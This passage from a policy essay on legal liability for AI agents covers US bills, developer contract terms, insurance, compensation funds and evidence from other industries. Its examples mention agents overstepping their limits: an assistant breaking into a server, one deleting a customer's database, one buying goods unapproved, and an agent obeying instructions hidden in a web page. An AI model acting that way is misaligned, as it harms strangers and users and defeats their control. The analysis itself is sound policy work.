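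The safe harbour is sensible when the professional checks the work. A lawyer who reads a draft contract can find its mistakes, has a licence to protect and usually carries insurance. But if an agent files documents or moves clients' money overnight, the lawyer can't check its work until after the harm has occurred. The safe harbour would then leave the lawyer responsible for an error that only the developer could have prevented. The rule wouldn't affect Alice's case, because she is not a professional serving a client.

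The White House took a similar position in its March 2026 legislative framework. As The Fulcrum summarises it, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability that could produce too many lawsuits. Ramakrishnan's example of the programming lesson supports giving developers some protection. But a complete exemption would also protect a developer that knew a customer was using its model for fraud and did nothing.

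Nobody misused Alice's assistant, so the exemption wouldn't protect the developer or Y. A harder case would be an agent that steals data because a criminal hid instructions in a web page. The developer would call this misuse by a third party, while the victim would say that an agent that follows strangers' instructions is badly designed. Congress would need to say which is right, because these attacks are among the main dangers of giving agents web access.

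### What a safe harbour should demand

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a broader bargain, in which developers receive immunity in exchange for outside audits and public disclosure. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a version of this in which an independent body would certify developers, and certified developers would have a defence to some claims for injury and property damage.

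The best argument for this bargain is that it answers Ramakrishnan's worry about developers who avoid looking for dangerous behaviour. With immunity, developers can test their models, report the results and let others learn from them. Smaller firms would also know in advance what they had to do.

The conditions determine whether the bargain improves safety. In the example with three firms, these are the results if the builder and the deployer have no liability and take no precautions:

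| Rule for the developer | What the developer does | Expected harm | Total cost | Who bears the expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Takes the $20,000 precaution | $60,000 | $80,000 | Developer |
| Immunity if it takes the precaution | Takes the $20,000 precaution | $60,000 | $80,000 | Victims |
| Immunity if it publishes $2,000 of documents | Publishes the documents only | $100,000 | $102,000 | Victims |

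A safe harbour with the right condition can therefore make developers as careful as strict liability does, though it leaves victims unpaid. A weak condition is worse than no liability, because the developer spends money on paperwork that prevents no harm. The paperwork might still help if it led deployers to take more care.

Setting the right condition for a shield requires knowing what makes an agent safe, which is also hard for courts to decide in a negligence case. Conditions in a statute also go out of date quickly, and a private body that certifies the developers who pay its fees has a reason to be lenient. Under the AI LEAD Act, a more cautious alternative, a court may consider compliance with a safety regulation as evidence for the developer, but compliance doesn't automatically defeat the claim. The developer therefore still has a reason to fix dangers that the regulation missed.

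### Liability in place of new rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

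Read literally, Bessent's principle would make creators strictly liable for whatever they build, which goes further than existing law. American law mostly requires the victim to prove carelessness or a defect, and often excludes financial loss. Eastland reports that few precedents settle how careful a developer must be, or how responsibility divides between the developer and whoever deploys the agent. If Congress passed nothing, Z would probably bear its own loss.

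The administration has also used warnings and voluntary promises. In October its AI task force told developers to report incidents and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences. In September AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", Roll Call reports. Z couldn't enforce those commitments, but a court might treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

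Regulation would still be useful alongside existing liability law, because an inspector can stop a dangerous test before anyone is harmed, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards.

### General duties of care and state law

Two other Senate drafts would impose a general duty of care. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). It therefore gives deployers a clearer reason to supervise agents than the AI LEAD Act does. The second draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

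*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a different duty. Agents that people appoint to act for them on large online platforms would have to act in their users' best interests. This could help Alice if her assistant favoured a shop that paid Y a commission, but it would not help Z, because an agent can break into a server while trying to serve its user.

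The drafts also differ in how much state law they would override. Most claims over agents would currently rest on state law. Stan reports that the second duty-of-care draft would override state AI laws. Blackburn's would override some of them but allow states to give greater protection, and the AI LEAD Act would override only state law that conflicts with it. A federal duty could leave victims worse off if it replaced their state claims and only the government could enforce it.

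A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers of certain models strictly liable to non-users when a model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a human had done it. This rule would closely fit Z's claim, because breaking into a server is a crime, but it would not make developers pay for every accident in which their models played a part. California's AB 316, by contrast, removes one defence without making a careful developer liable.

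| Proposal | Status | Who pays | What the victim must show | Alice's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse the system, or stand in for a developer that can't pay | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Identity-theft victims may claim from Y and the model developer; Z probably can't sue |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Developers and operators | Inadequate safeguards by a developer, or knowledge by an operator | Z may recover if the safeguards were inadequate; Alice owes nothing |
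| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Developers | That the agent caused the harm | Z may recover even if everyone was careful, provided the text covers financial loss |
| RISE Act | Introduced June 2025 | Often the professional instead of the developer | Recklessness or wilful misconduct, to claim from a protected developer | No effect |
| White House framework | Policy proposal, March 2026 | Not the developer, if a third party misused the tool | Whatever other law requires | No misuse, so no shield; victims must rely on existing law |
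| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Draft, March 2026 | Developers and deployers | Failure to take care against foreseeable harm | Nobody pays if every firm took care |

None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

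## Contracts, insolvency and insurance: where the loss finally falls

A liable firm can often pass the loss on, to a customer by contract or to an insurer for a premium. If it does neither and cannot pay, the victim bears the loss. This affects safety as well as compensation, because a firm has less reason to prevent a loss that someone else will bear.

### When firms can bargain around the law

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase considered a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and trample the crops. If the rancher is liable, he will build a fence whenever it costs less than the crops it saves. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay for the same fence. As long as the two can bargain easily, the fence will be built under either rule, and the law only affects who pays for it.

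A model developer and an agent builder can also shift the loss between them through the price of the model. Suppose an agent causes $50,000 of expected harm to strangers, who can claim for it. If the law makes the developer pay, the developer will charge $50,000 more for the model than it could if the builder had to pay. The builder's total cost is therefore the same under either rule, and both firms gain from agreeing on any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

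Z and the people whose data leaked in Alice's case can't take part in this bargain, because they don't know before the break-in that Y's assistant puts them at risk. If the law gives them no claim, the developer and Y save nothing by preventing the harm, however well they negotiate with each other.

Bargaining also fails when buyers can't tell which model is safer, but a developer's promise to cover losses could help. In the earlier example with three firms, suppose the builder and the deployer take care. A developer that promises to pay for every accident expects to spend $50,000 in total if it takes its $20,000 precaution and $70,000 if it doesn't. The safer developer can offer the promise at a lower price, so buyers could infer something about a model's safety from that price.

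A developer with far more bargaining power than its customers can still profit from a term that makes the right party take care, because customers will pay more for better terms unless they don't read them or can't estimate the risk. To help parties with little bargaining power, IMDA's working group suggested studying simpler dispute procedures, presumptions that ease proof, and special liability rules for particular sectors.

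### What developers' terms provide

Developers publish standard terms, though large customers may negotiate better ones. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (version online in late November 2026) provide its models "as is" and leave customers to decide where a human should review the output. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make individual users responsible for all "Actions", meaning what the software does on their behalf.

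The most detailed provisions on agents are in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which make the customer responsible for supervising an agent and for what it does, including purchases it makes on the customer's behalf. A separate services agreement limits liability. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI promised that its services would work largely as documented but gave no other warranty. A later version, effective January 2026, keeps the same 12-month liability cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

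| | Anthropic, business terms | Anthropic, consumer terms | OpenAI, business terms of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the developer owes the customer | Fees from the past 12 months, except under an indemnity | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Payments from the past 12 months, except under an indemnity or for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property |
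| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Those related to its inputs or data, or to prohibited uses | Almost any arising from use of the service or its actions | Those related to its applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |

Consumers have the least bargaining power but give the widest indemnity. Anthropic's business customers agree to cover only certain claims, while individual users agree to cover claims arising from any use of the service. Courts may refuse to enforce this promise against a consumer, and Anthropic's terms apply only as far as the law allows. Even if a court enforced the promise, Anthropic would recover little from a user who had no money.

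The cap in Anthropic's business terms applies even to negligence and strict product liability. The terms also exclude lost profits and lost data. Suppose a software company pays $6,000 a year to use a model directly, and the model erases data worth $200,000. The company could recover at most $6,000, and perhaps nothing. PocketOS, by contrast, used Anthropic's model through an agent that Cursor supplied, so it would have to look first at Cursor's terms.

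OpenAI's agent terms leave some room for argument over who pays for unauthorised purchases. In February 2025 its Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his approval, as Americans for Responsible Innovation recount. OpenAI had built in safeguards meant to prevent such purchases. Under the current terms, a customer in his position would be responsible for transactions made on his behalf, but he could argue that these don't include a purchase he never authorised.

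The shop selling the product may also have agreed to terms that limit liability. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that supply product listings, cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000.

Customers have the least protection when they use experimental features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for trial services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less, and offer no indemnity. Google Cloud's December 2025 terms set the limit for pre-release products at $25,000 or its ordinary cap, whichever was lower. A low cap may be reasonable in return for early access, but customers then bear most of the risk when the developer knows least about how the product fails.

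Developers will accept more risk if customers insist. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Google Cloud covers claims over both its training data and what its models generate. OpenAI's promise excludes customers who disable or ignore its safety features, which gives customers a reason to use them. An indemnity for break-ins could carry the same condition, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms don't offer one.

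### How an indemnity changes who pays

Suppose Y had built Alice's assistant on an OpenAI model under the May 2025 agreement, and Z won $200,000 from OpenAI. The assistant would be one of Y's applications, so Y would have to reimburse OpenAI in full. A statute that made developers strictly liable would therefore leave the cost with the builder, unless it also restricted such indemnities.

The dispute would be closer under Anthropic's business terms. Anthropic could argue that Z's claim related to an input, since Alice had asked for the booking, or that the break-in was a prohibited use. Y could answer that the claim was about the model's training. Y doesn't have to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement, but negligence is not on that list.

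The caps matter when a builder pays for harm caused by a defective model and seeks contribution from the developer. If Y paid a victim $300,000 and had spent $20,000 on the model that year, the developer could argue that it owed Y no more than $20,000. A court might decide that the cap doesn't apply to contribution, but if the cap does apply, the developer loses most of its reason to fix the model. Victims could still sue the developer directly, because they never agreed to the cap.

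A right to contribution will therefore keep developers careful only if the law stops standard contract terms from overriding it. The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability, but courts would have to decide whether a cap agreed between two companies is unreasonable.

Some contract terms help safety. Anthropic may suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy, and it owes nothing for losses the suspension causes. Without that protection, a developer might hesitate to cut off a dangerous agent for fear that the customer would sue.

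### Firms that can't pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes will spend too little on care under strict liability, because it ignores the part of the loss it cannot pay.

Suppose a builder is solely liable for a $1,000,000 harm and can cut its probability by 2 percentage points for $15,000. If the builder can pay the full amount, the precaution reduces its expected liability by $20,000 (2% of $1,000,000), so it takes the precaution. If it has only $400,000, it can't lose more than that, so the reduction is only $8,000 and it doesn't take the precaution. The builder needs at least $750,000 in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost. If the builder with $400,000 does cause the harm, the victim also can't recover the remaining $600,000 from it.

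A negligence rule can give the same builder a stronger incentive to take care. If the other firms take care, the probability of an accident is 5% when the builder is careless and 3% when it is careful. A careless builder with $400,000 in assets expects to pay $20,000 in damages. Taking care costs $15,000 and frees it from liability, so it takes care, but victims of the remaining accidents receive nothing.

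Many agent builders are start-ups whose main assets are software and staff, from which a victim can't easily recover damages. A larger company can deliberately create the same problem by putting a risky agent into a subsidiary with little money, since a parent company generally isn't liable for its subsidiary's debts. Both kinds of firm have an incentive to run too many agents because they don't bear the full cost of the accidents.

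Making the developer jointly liable can solve much of this. If the builder has $400,000, the developer must pay the other $600,000, so the builder's precaution saves the developer $12,000. The builder would pay up to $8,000 towards the precaution and the developer up to $12,000, which is together more than its $15,000 cost. The developer could offer the builder a discount for taking the precaution, or refuse to supply builders that don't. Either approach works only if the developer can check that the builder has taken the precaution.

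Requiring customers to prove they are insured doesn't suit open-weight models. A developer that hosts its model can cut off customers who don't comply, but one that has published its model can't enforce the requirement, and whoever runs the model may be anonymous, poor or abroad.

For very large harms, such as the $10 trillion disaster in the earlier example, even the richest developer is judgment-proof. Dividing liability differently can't solve this, because the companies in the chain don't have enough money between them. Weil's punitive damages for smaller accidents would collect some of the money before such a disaster, and so would insurance premiums.

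### What insurance does to care

Insurance ensures that victims get paid, up to the policy limit. Its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the customer is. The table uses the same builder and assumes that the premium equals expected claims, with nothing added for the insurer's costs.

| Builder's position | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Takes it? | Victim of a $1,000,000 loss receives |
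|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample assets, no insurance | $50,000 | $45,000 | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| $400,000, no insurance | $20,000 | $27,000 | No | $400,000 |
| Full insurance, premium reflects care | $50,000 | $45,000 | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| Full insurance, same premium for everyone | $50,000 | $65,000 | No | $1,000,000 |

The poorer builder won't buy full insurance voluntarily. It would pay a premium of at least $30,000 to cover claims that would otherwise cost it only $12,000 to $20,000, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. This is the usual argument for making liability insurance compulsory.

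Compulsory insurance can also reduce care, as Shavell found. A builder with $800,000 and no insurance takes the precaution, because doing so saves it $16,000. If the law makes the builder buy full cover and the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the builder stops taking the precaution. Victims are then compensated more reliably, but there are more accidents.

Insurers have several ways to avoid this. They can set a *deductible*, the first part of each claim, which the customer must pay. But with a $100,000 deductible, the precaution saves the builder only $2,000 on average, and the deductible would have to reach $750,000 to change the builder's decision. An audit is more promising. If an insurer can confirm for $3,000 that the builder requires approval before its agent deletes data, the precaution and the audit together cost $18,000 and prevent $20,000 of expected harm.

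An insurer can run the same agent thousands of times before setting a price, and in that respect agents are easier to inspect than many other risks. But the results apply only to the version tested, and a new model, a new tool or wider permissions may make them worthless. An insurer therefore learns little from a yearly audit of an agent that changes every month.

The larger problem is that one flaw can affect every customer at once. An insurer with 1,000 policies like this builder's, each with an independent 5% chance of a claim per year, can expect about 50 claims a year and will rarely see many more. If all 1,000 agents run on the same model, a single flaw might produce 1,000 claims, or $1 billion, in one week. The insurer has to hold money in case that happens, limit how many agents it covers on any one model, or refuse to insure them.

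### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer can add them to a general liability policy, the basic cover that most businesses carry, so that it no longer covers claims for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. One version applies only to a business's products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes, that applies to almost any actual or alleged use of AI.

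These exclusions remove less protection from agents' victims than they might seem to, because general liability policies mostly cover physical harm. The standard American wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so even without the exclusions, such a policy probably wouldn't have paid for Z's downtime or PocketOS's database. Businesses usually insure against such losses through cyber or professional liability policies, so exclusions in those policies matter more for agents.

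The effect of an insurance exclusion on a firm's care depends on how much money the firm has. A large bank that loses its cover must pay for its agent's accidents itself, so it has a strong reason to supervise the agent. A small firm may carry on as before, leaving its victims with nobody to collect from. Some small firms may not notice the change until an insurer rejects a claim.

Specialist firms now sell separate policies for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses caused by an AI system performing worse than expected. It assesses the system first to set a baseline, and a policy might pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, tests agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and offers insurance alongside certification.

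The economic model recommends testing agents before insuring them, but these businesses are too young for their claims records to show whether their tests prevent accidents. Their policies may also fail to cover the worst behaviour. A policy that pays only when average performance falls wouldn't pay if Alice's assistant booked classes as accurately as ever but broke into a server once in every 10,000 attempts. A firm that sells both certificates and insurance at least loses money when it certifies a dangerous agent, provided that it or its insurer keeps a significant share of the risk.

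### Compulsory cover for agents

A legislature could require builders or deployers to carry liability insurance, as many countries require car owners to do. This would turn a victim's claim against a start-up into a claim against an insurer. It would also give insurers some of the power of a regulator, because a builder that no insurer would accept couldn't sell its agent.

That power is useful if insurers can tell dangerous agents from safe ones. If they can't, they may charge everyone the same high premium or refuse small firms they know little about. The law would also have to require cover for purely financial losses, which motor insurance leaves out.

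An insurance requirement would be harder to enforce for AI agents than for cars because agents have no equivalent of a number plate. The law could require developers that host their own models to check that business customers are insured before giving them access. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers could avoid this check.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced an extreme version of the insurance problem in the 1950s. Power companies and their suppliers were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible harm. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

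The Act now provides two layers of compensation for victims. The operator of each large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. The operator's liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

The operator's cover also protects anyone else who might be liable, such as the company that made a faulty valve. Lawyers call this *channelling* because it directs all claims to one source of money. After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up most defences that depend on fault. Many other countries go further and make the operator the only party victims can sue.

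For victims, this is a large improvement over claiming against several suppliers, as long as the harm stays below the cap. The effect on care is mixed. Operators have a financial reason to watch one another, since each may have to pay for its competitors' accidents, but the suppliers have little reason to fear claims. In the example with three firms, the total cost is $80,000 if the developer bears all liability and cannot recover from the others, compared with $70,000 if it can recover from careless firms. A cap also weakens the incentive to take care, just as a lack of assets does. If the law capped the builder's liability at $400,000, even a rich builder would save only $8,000 by taking a precaution that costs $15,000.

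Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for *critical AI occurrences*, meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to insure against this liability. Trout expects insurers to study how such disasters might happen, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, as he argues nuclear insurers have done.

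The proposal suits disasters much better than everyday accidents. The break-in in Alice's case would be too small to qualify, so ordinary liability would still apply. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a government could find them and check their insurance. These companies also control the design choices most likely to matter in a disaster. But their insurers would be pricing events that have never occurred, whereas nuclear insurers know what a reactor accident looks like and where it will happen.

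*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government should cover losses too large for any private insurer and charge developers a fee that reflects their risk. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. The fee would give developers a reason to reduce the risk of a disaster they could never pay for. But experts disagree widely about such risks, so the fee could be far too high or too low.

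### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without proof of fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this the "net" and values it for quick relief. New Zealand has run such a scheme for accidental injuries since 1974, and in exchange people there generally can't sue over them. In the United States, a tax on each vaccine dose finances a fund that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries.

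A fund could help people whom every liability rule leaves out. It could pay when nobody can trace the agent, when the firm responsible has no money, or when everyone was careful. If the fund covered financial harm, the identity-theft victims in Alice's case would have to show only that an agent caused their loss. This coverage would be expensive because one leak can affect millions of people and fraudulent claims would be hard to detect, so the fund would probably have to limit each payment.

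A flat levy to pay for the fund gives firms almost no reason to take care. Suppose 1,000 builders share the fund's cost equally. A builder that spends $15,000 on a precaution saves the fund $20,000, but its own levy falls by only $20. Charging more to firms with worse safety records would help, but a small builder may go years without an accident, so its record may be a poor guide to its risk.

The fund could instead pay the victim first and then claim from any firm that was careless. Builders and developers would still pay for their own carelessness, and the fund could afford the experts and repeated tests that an individual victim can't. But a bankrupt builder would pay little, so the fund would do more to encourage care if the law also required builders to carry insurance that the fund could claim against.

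## What has been measured: liability, safety and innovation in other industries

The theory predicts that people and firms take more care when they have to pay for accidents, but not how much more, or how often they will abandon a product instead. Economists have measured both responses in other industries, usually by comparing firms or people affected by a sudden change in liability with similar ones that weren't.

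### Suppliers that stopped selling

In the 1980s, Vitek made the leading American jaw implant, using a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont's total revenue from jaw implants was a few thousand dollars. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could still pay damages, in 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or over $60,000 per lawsuit.

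DuPont had relied on the component-supplier rule, the same rule that would protect a developer whose model was sound. The rule protected DuPont, but too slowly and expensively to be worth relying on again. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes how suppliers reacted to these suits and to similar ones over silicone breast implants. DuPont refused to sell to makers of any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying them in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof of insurance.

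A simple model shows why a supplier might leave a market instead of raising its price. Suppose it sells to one small, risky market and many safe ones. Let *l* be its expected liability for each unit sold in the risky market, on a scale where 1 is the most any buyer there would pay. The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2, and a fraction (1 − *l*)/2 of possible buyers pay it. Half of them buy if there is no liability, and a quarter buy if *l* is 0.5. Once *l* reaches 1, no price that buyers would pay earns a profit, so the supplier leaves and sells only in the safe markets.

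Galasso and Luo measured the effect on invention using 46,645 American patents on medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the products themselves had failed, and compared other implants with medical devices that aren't implants. Before 1990 the two groups followed similar trends. After that, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other devices. That is 0.56 fewer patents a year in an average implant category, which would otherwise have produced 1.54. The decline was among customers of the suppliers who faced the lawsuits. Patents on the polymers themselves didn't fall, even at DuPont.

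The main doubt is whether the suppliers' withdrawal caused the fall. Patients might have lost confidence in implants, or implant makers might have feared lawsuits against themselves. Foreign firms that sold implants in the United States had the same worries but could more easily buy materials abroad, and their patenting fell significantly less than American firms' did. Hospital records also show no significant drop in implant operations. The withdrawal was therefore probably an important cause, though perhaps not the only one. It is harder to say whether patients lost out, because some of the missing implants might have been dangerous. Galasso and Luo estimate the lost benefit at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure doesn't fully count the injuries avoided.

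### The 1998 shield, and how far a model resembles a polymer

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. The Act lets a supplier of raw materials or components for implants ask a court to dismiss it from a case early if it took no part in designing, testing or making the implant and its material was not itself dangerous or defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting had recovered relative to other devices. The recovery is weaker evidence of liability's effect than the earlier fall, because implant makers had meanwhile found other materials and offered suppliers better indemnities and insurance, which might also explain it.

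Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, because large suppliers sell general-purpose inputs to start-ups whose products may cause harm that is hard to predict. The comparison fits only in some respects.

| | Polymer supplier in 1990 | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' ability to pay | The leading jaw implant maker went bankrupt | Many agent builders are start-ups |
| Revenue from the risky market | About 0.005% of what polymers earned in other industries | Probably large for agents as a whole, but small for some risky uses |
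| Influence on the accident | The implant maker chose the design and the material | The model chooses the agent's actions |
| Control after the sale | None | Considerable if the developer hosts the model, almost none if it publishes the weights |

A developer is unlikely to give up agents altogether, because it earns too much from them. It might well forbid particular uses, such as agents that handle hospital records, if they earned it little and exposed it to large claims. The builders with the fewest alternatives would suffer most. In the implant study, patenting fell less for the six largest device firms, which could afford to offer suppliers indemnities and insurance.

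The study is the best evidence for the worry behind the liability shields that some members of Congress want for developers. But a shield copied from the 1998 Act would be narrower than most of those proposals. It wouldn't protect a developer whose model tended to break into servers, since such a model would probably count as dangerous or defective. It would mainly help developers of sound models get out of lawsuits quickly. As a result, people harmed by an agent whose builder had gone bankrupt would lose the chance of a settlement from the developer.

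### When victims sue the maker

Lawsuits against the maker itself appear to do less lasting damage to innovation. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company defending a large group of lawsuits over one kind of device was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of that kind during the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average. Applications from competitors selling the same kind of device also fell, but by less. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and neither patenting nor work on other kinds of device declined. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

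Companies don't attract lawsuits at random, so the slowdown might reflect a troubled product instead of the litigation. To address this, the study uses two regulatory circumstances that happened to affect litigation. For twenty years the US Food and Drug Administration kept some injury reports in a database that the public couldn't see, which affected how likely victims were to sue. In 2008 a Supreme Court ruling blocked many claims over the most strictly regulated devices. Tests based on each confirmed that litigation reduced new applications. An AI company might respond to a lawsuit much faster, however, because it can release a new model whenever it likes, while medical devices need official approval.

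Studies suggest that liability's effect on research spending depends on how much liability firms face. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs. At the average level of those costs, liability raised the ratio of research and development spending to sales by 15%, for example from $100 million to $115 million on the same sales. At very high costs, liability lowered that ratio.

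The change of sign makes economic sense because a firm with moderate liability costs can reduce them by inventing a safer product, while one with very high costs may do better to withdraw the product or never launch it. But the evidence compares firms in the 1980s and doesn't track what happened when the law changed. Firms that do more research may face more claims because they sell newer products. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, concedes that cause and effect are difficult to separate. He also notes that industries with many patents have high liability costs relative to sales, and suspects that courts dislike unfamiliar risks. If he is right, AI developers could reach the range where liability discourages innovation sooner than makers of familiar products would.

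Nobody knows where that range begins for AI, so the finding can't show whether a particular bill goes too far. But it is evidence against the claim that liability always holds back innovation. So is a 2017 finding, which Galasso and Luo cite, that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer devices.

Another objection is that liability may add little to what the market already does. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, partly because an unsafe product loses sales. A deployer like PocketOS can take its business elsewhere after an agent deletes its database. Z, the cloud provider in Alice's case, can't do this because it isn't a customer of Company Y, so market pressure protects strangers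 much less.

### Old aircraft and their pilots

Compensation can also make customers less careful, but this is hard to measure because manufacturers usually change their products when liability changes. One exception is the US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. Manufacturers could do little to change planes that old, so any sudden improvement in safety had to come from pilots and owners.

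Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. A plane's chance of an accident fell by about 11% once its manufacturer was no longer liable for it. The estimate was almost the same for planes already over 18 years old in 1994 and for planes that reached 18 in later years. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives a fall of 13.6%, taken from the published version of the paper.

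Pilots and owners seem to have changed their behavior. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds, and owners retired old planes sooner. Safety habits were harder to measure, because the records covered only planes that had crashed, and careful pilots crash less. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at crashes that investigators blamed on the weather alone. In these crashes, pilots of planes without liability cover were more likely to have filed a flight plan, and their planes were more likely to have had a recent inspection.

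The study's main weakness is that serious accidents didn't decline significantly. Minor accidents were only 12% of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce an 11% fall overall. Helland and Tabarrok themselves think that effect is too large. Pilots already have every reason to avoid a fatal crash, so financial incentives plausibly affect mainly lesser risks, but the exact 11% figure deserves little weight.

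The finding suggests that a business might supervise an agent more closely if it couldn't recover its own losses from the builder. It is a poor guide to liability towards strangers, because the pilots were protecting themselves and their own planes. It also doesn't cover how manufacturers behave when they are no longer liable for products they can still change, such as hosted models. The closest match to an old aeroplane is an open-weight model that people still run years after its release.

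Heavy liability on aircraft makers may have made flying more dangerous by keeping older planes in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They blame this increase for a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft, which left pilots flying older ones. The ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. If other causes also reduced sales, liability is responsible for only part of the higher accident rate. Businesses might likewise keep an old, less reliable AI agent because liability has made its replacement too expensive. This risk is smaller for hosted models, because the developer can retire the old version.

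### Insured drivers

Between 1970 and 1998, most American states made car insurance compulsory. Some also adopted *no-fault* rules, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the accident, and people with lesser injuries can't sue. Both changes reduce what a careless driver expects to pay. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compared states before and after they changed their laws.

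Cohen and Dehejia found that no-fault rules raised road deaths by about 6%, which across the whole country would be between 2,400 and 3,200 deaths a year. Most states that adopted no-fault rules made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier researchers had measured the two changes together. Cohen and Dehejia separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. The rise shrank and lost statistical significance when they looked only at the four years around each change, though that left them with far less data. Earlier studies had disagreed, with some finding more deaths, some no effect and one a decrease.

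The results for insurance are less certain. Compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each one-point drop in that share raises deaths by 2%, so the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%. But a direct comparison of deaths before and after the laws found no clear increase. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, drove more carefully. That may be right, but it makes their estimate depend on a chain of assumptions. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, adds some support, since states that raised the minimum amount of cover had higher death rates.

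These results give some reason to fear that compulsory insurance for agents would make builders careless if every builder paid the same premium. Insured drivers still have a reason to be careful, because they risk their own lives in a crash. An agent builder risks only money and its reputation, so insurance could weaken its incentive to be careful more than it weakens a driver's. Audits by insurers would strengthen that incentive.

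### What AI companies have done

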